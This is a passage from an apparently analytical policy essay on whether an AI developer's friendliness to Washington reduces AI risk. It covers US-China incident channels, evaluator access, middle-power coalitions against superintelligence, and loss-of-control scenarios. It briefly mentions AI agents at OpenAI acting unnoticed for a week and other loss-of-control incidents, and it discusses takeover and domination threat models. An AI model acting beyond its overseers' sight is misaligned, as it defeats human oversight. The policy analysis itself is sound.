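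RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that helping to make Chinese AI safer could also make it more capable. It suggests that incident reporting and risk-management procedures are the safer topics for cooperation. Cooperation with friendly countries could go further. American specialists could spend a year inside Mistral or a Korean laboratory, reading its code and testing its security, with much less fear of strengthening an opponent.

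A friendly owner may still refuse access to outside evaluators. In 2026 the US government withheld new models from Britain's testing institute for several weeks, although the institute had been good at finding faults. A friendly owner may also hide things from the evaluators it admits. Israel let American inspectors visit its reactor at Dimona in the 1960s but hid the underground plant where it separated plutonium, so the visits reassured the US government more than they should have. A friendly developer could give evaluators the same false reassurance by choosing what they see, so its willingness to admit them is worth much less than their freedom to look where they like.

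### Rivals can cooperate too

If rivals also cooperate on safety, friendliness is a weaker guide to which owners are careful. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the two governments would also share methods of testing AI through a new dialogue.

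In November, President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, announced the agreement after the two met in Shenzhen (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The same week, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. The two governments evidently didn't think they had to trust each other to agree on something that served them both.

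Either side could make these promises far more easily than it could let the other's inspectors into a laboratory. An incident channel helps only when the owner knows an incident has happened. OpenAI could not have warned anyone during the week when it had not noticed what its agents were doing.

A rival may also be careful for its own sake. Ding told Schmidt Sciences, which supports his research, that China has a remarkable safety record in civil aviation and nuclear power and often leads the world on measures of safety in both. Chinese airlines were notably dangerous in the early 1990s and improved partly with help from Boeing and American regulators. A plane crash in China mostly kills Chinese passengers, so Beijing had reason to prevent crashes whether or not it was friendly to Washington. Losing control of an AI system could likewise hurt its owner first.

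But cooperation between rivals breaks more easily. China and the United States opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing ten years ago. According to NTI, an American nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, strategic competition has since derailed official contacts on nuclear security. Experts from the two countries still met at the centre in July 2026, but such meetings can't commit either government to anything. Friendship probably makes safety work deeper and longer-lasting, even though rivals can manage the simpler kinds.

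### If developers solve control, or AI turns out to be ordinary

Some people expect AI to become extremely powerful but think developers will keep it under control. If they are right, loss of control is no longer a danger, which leaves three of the four in premise 2. Setting the chance of losing control to zero in the worked example, and changing nothing else, raises the share of harm that friendliness removes from 34 percent to 60 percent. That is still well short of the 89 percent for nuclear weapons, because thieves could steal the model just as easily, commerce would still spread it, and its capability would keep growing.

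The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic make this optimism hard to accept for 2026. It could still prove right about later systems, since both companies have learned from their mistakes and nobody has shown that the problem is insoluble. But a government deciding whether to accept an entrant next year has to judge the methods the entrant will use then.

Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, see AI as a normal technology. They doubt that it will be overwhelmingly powerful in anyone's hands, and they expect it to spread only as fast as companies and institutions can change. If they are right, the word "large" has to come out of premise 2, and step 4 no longer follows. If the total risk from a Korean AI program is small, accepting it is safer than accepting a Korean bomb, however the risk divides between the owner's intentions and everything else. Step 3 is only about shares of the risk, so it could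 still be true, but it would hardly matter.

The view that AI is an ordinary technology also removes most of the case for a democratic lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that if AI gives nobody the power to dominate, losing the race is much less frightening, because other nations can resist the winner together and may catch up. It is therefore inconsistent to demand a democratic lead on the grounds that AI will let one state rule the world, while dismissing loss of control on the grounds that AI is ordinary.

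Governments don't judge the safety of ordinary technology mainly by its maker's nationality. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, China grounded the plane in March 2019, two days before the United States did. Nationality matters more when governments fear spying or a cut in supply, as they did with Huawei's equipment. If AI were an ordinary industry, governments would have good reason to prefer suppliers from friendly countries, but they would still need to inspect those suppliers' products for safety.

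### How a friendly superpower looks from Paris or Seoul

France and South Korea have to judge how far they trust the United States, as it does with them. In 2025 Alex Amadori, Gabriel Alfour and colleagues argued that an unrestrained race to superintelligence would probably end with one superpower dominating the world, a war to prevent that, or a loss of control. A middle power would have little influence over which of these happened. France would come out well only if the United States won without a war, kept control of its AI and then respected French independence.

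If each of those three things had an 80 percent chance, all three would happen only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). Complete confidence in American goodwill would raise the last chance to 100 percent, but the chance of all three to only 64 percent. These numbers are invented, but the limit is real, because goodwill has no effect on whether an American laboratory can control its systems and may not prevent a war with China.

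Middle powers also have reason to doubt American goodwill. In January 2026 President Trump threatened eight European NATO allies with tariffs to get Greenland from Denmark, then withdrew the threat. The order that cut off Anthropic's foreign users came five months later. An American government with a superintelligence would have much stronger ways to pressure its allies.

Amadori and colleagues propose that middle powers join together to prevent anyone, including the United States, from building superintelligence. Members would agree not to build it, check one another's compliance and put increasing pressure on states that kept pursuing it. They could start without Washington and Beijing, which would need to lead the treaty drafted at MIRI. Dutch chip-making machines and Korean memory chips would give the coalition some leverage. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026)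 also concludes from past cyber crises that middle powers are stronger together.

But export controls already keep ASML's most advanced machines out of China, so a new embargo would hurt the United States far more. It could put China ahead, and most members trust China less. Members might accept that if they think superintelligence would be equally fatal in anyone's hands, but not if they mainly fear a hostile owner, so the dispute about premise 2 would arise within the coalition too.

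Many possible members also depend on the state they would be pressuring. South Korea hosts about 28,500 American troops and relies on an American nuclear guarantee. It would have to be very frightened of American AI to risk losing that protection against North Korea.

A government that worries more about its sovereignty than about human extinction may prefer other options. It could bargain with Washington for access to the best models or build nuclear weapons. A bomb relies on 80-year-old science and may cost less than keeping up with the AI frontier. If middle powers responded to superintelligence by building bombs, fear of a friendly superpower's AI would become a cause of the friendly proliferation that American experts already debate.

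Hatz's review describes a further obstacle, the lack of agreement between the superpowers. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control because the proposal seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The NPT came two decades later, once both superpowers felt vulnerable and saw a common interest in stopping others from getting nuclear weapons. Washington and Beijing do not yet see AI that way. The middle powers have described their exposure to a friendly superpower convincingly, but they have no plan that clearly works unless at least one superpower consents.

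### When to give friendliness more weight

An owner's friendliness should matter most when the owner can reliably control its system and keep the weights secret, because its intentions then determine nearly everything the system does. Those intentions matter even more if the system would let the owner dominate other states. Friendliness should also matter more if the dangerous period is short. If a friendship has a 2 percent chance of breaking down each year, as assumed earlier, it has a 94 percent chance of lasting three years. A patron worried about the next model therefore has a much easier forecast to make than one that accepts a nuclear arsenal for half a century.

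Friendliness deserves extra weight when it brings access that a rival would refuse. A Korean developer might let outside evaluators watch its training runs, report its failures to Washington and allow American specialists to repair its security. Those arrangements would lower the risk of accidents and theft, and the alliance would help make them possible. A friendly developer that refuses them should get no credit for the fact that it could have accepted.

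Friendliness should matter little when a developer publishes the weights of a model more dangerous than any already available, sells access to customers it can't identify, or runs capable agents without monitoring them. The developer's intentions then have little effect on who uses the model or what it does. If the developer later stops these practices, its government's friendliness will matter more, even if relations with Washington haven't improved.
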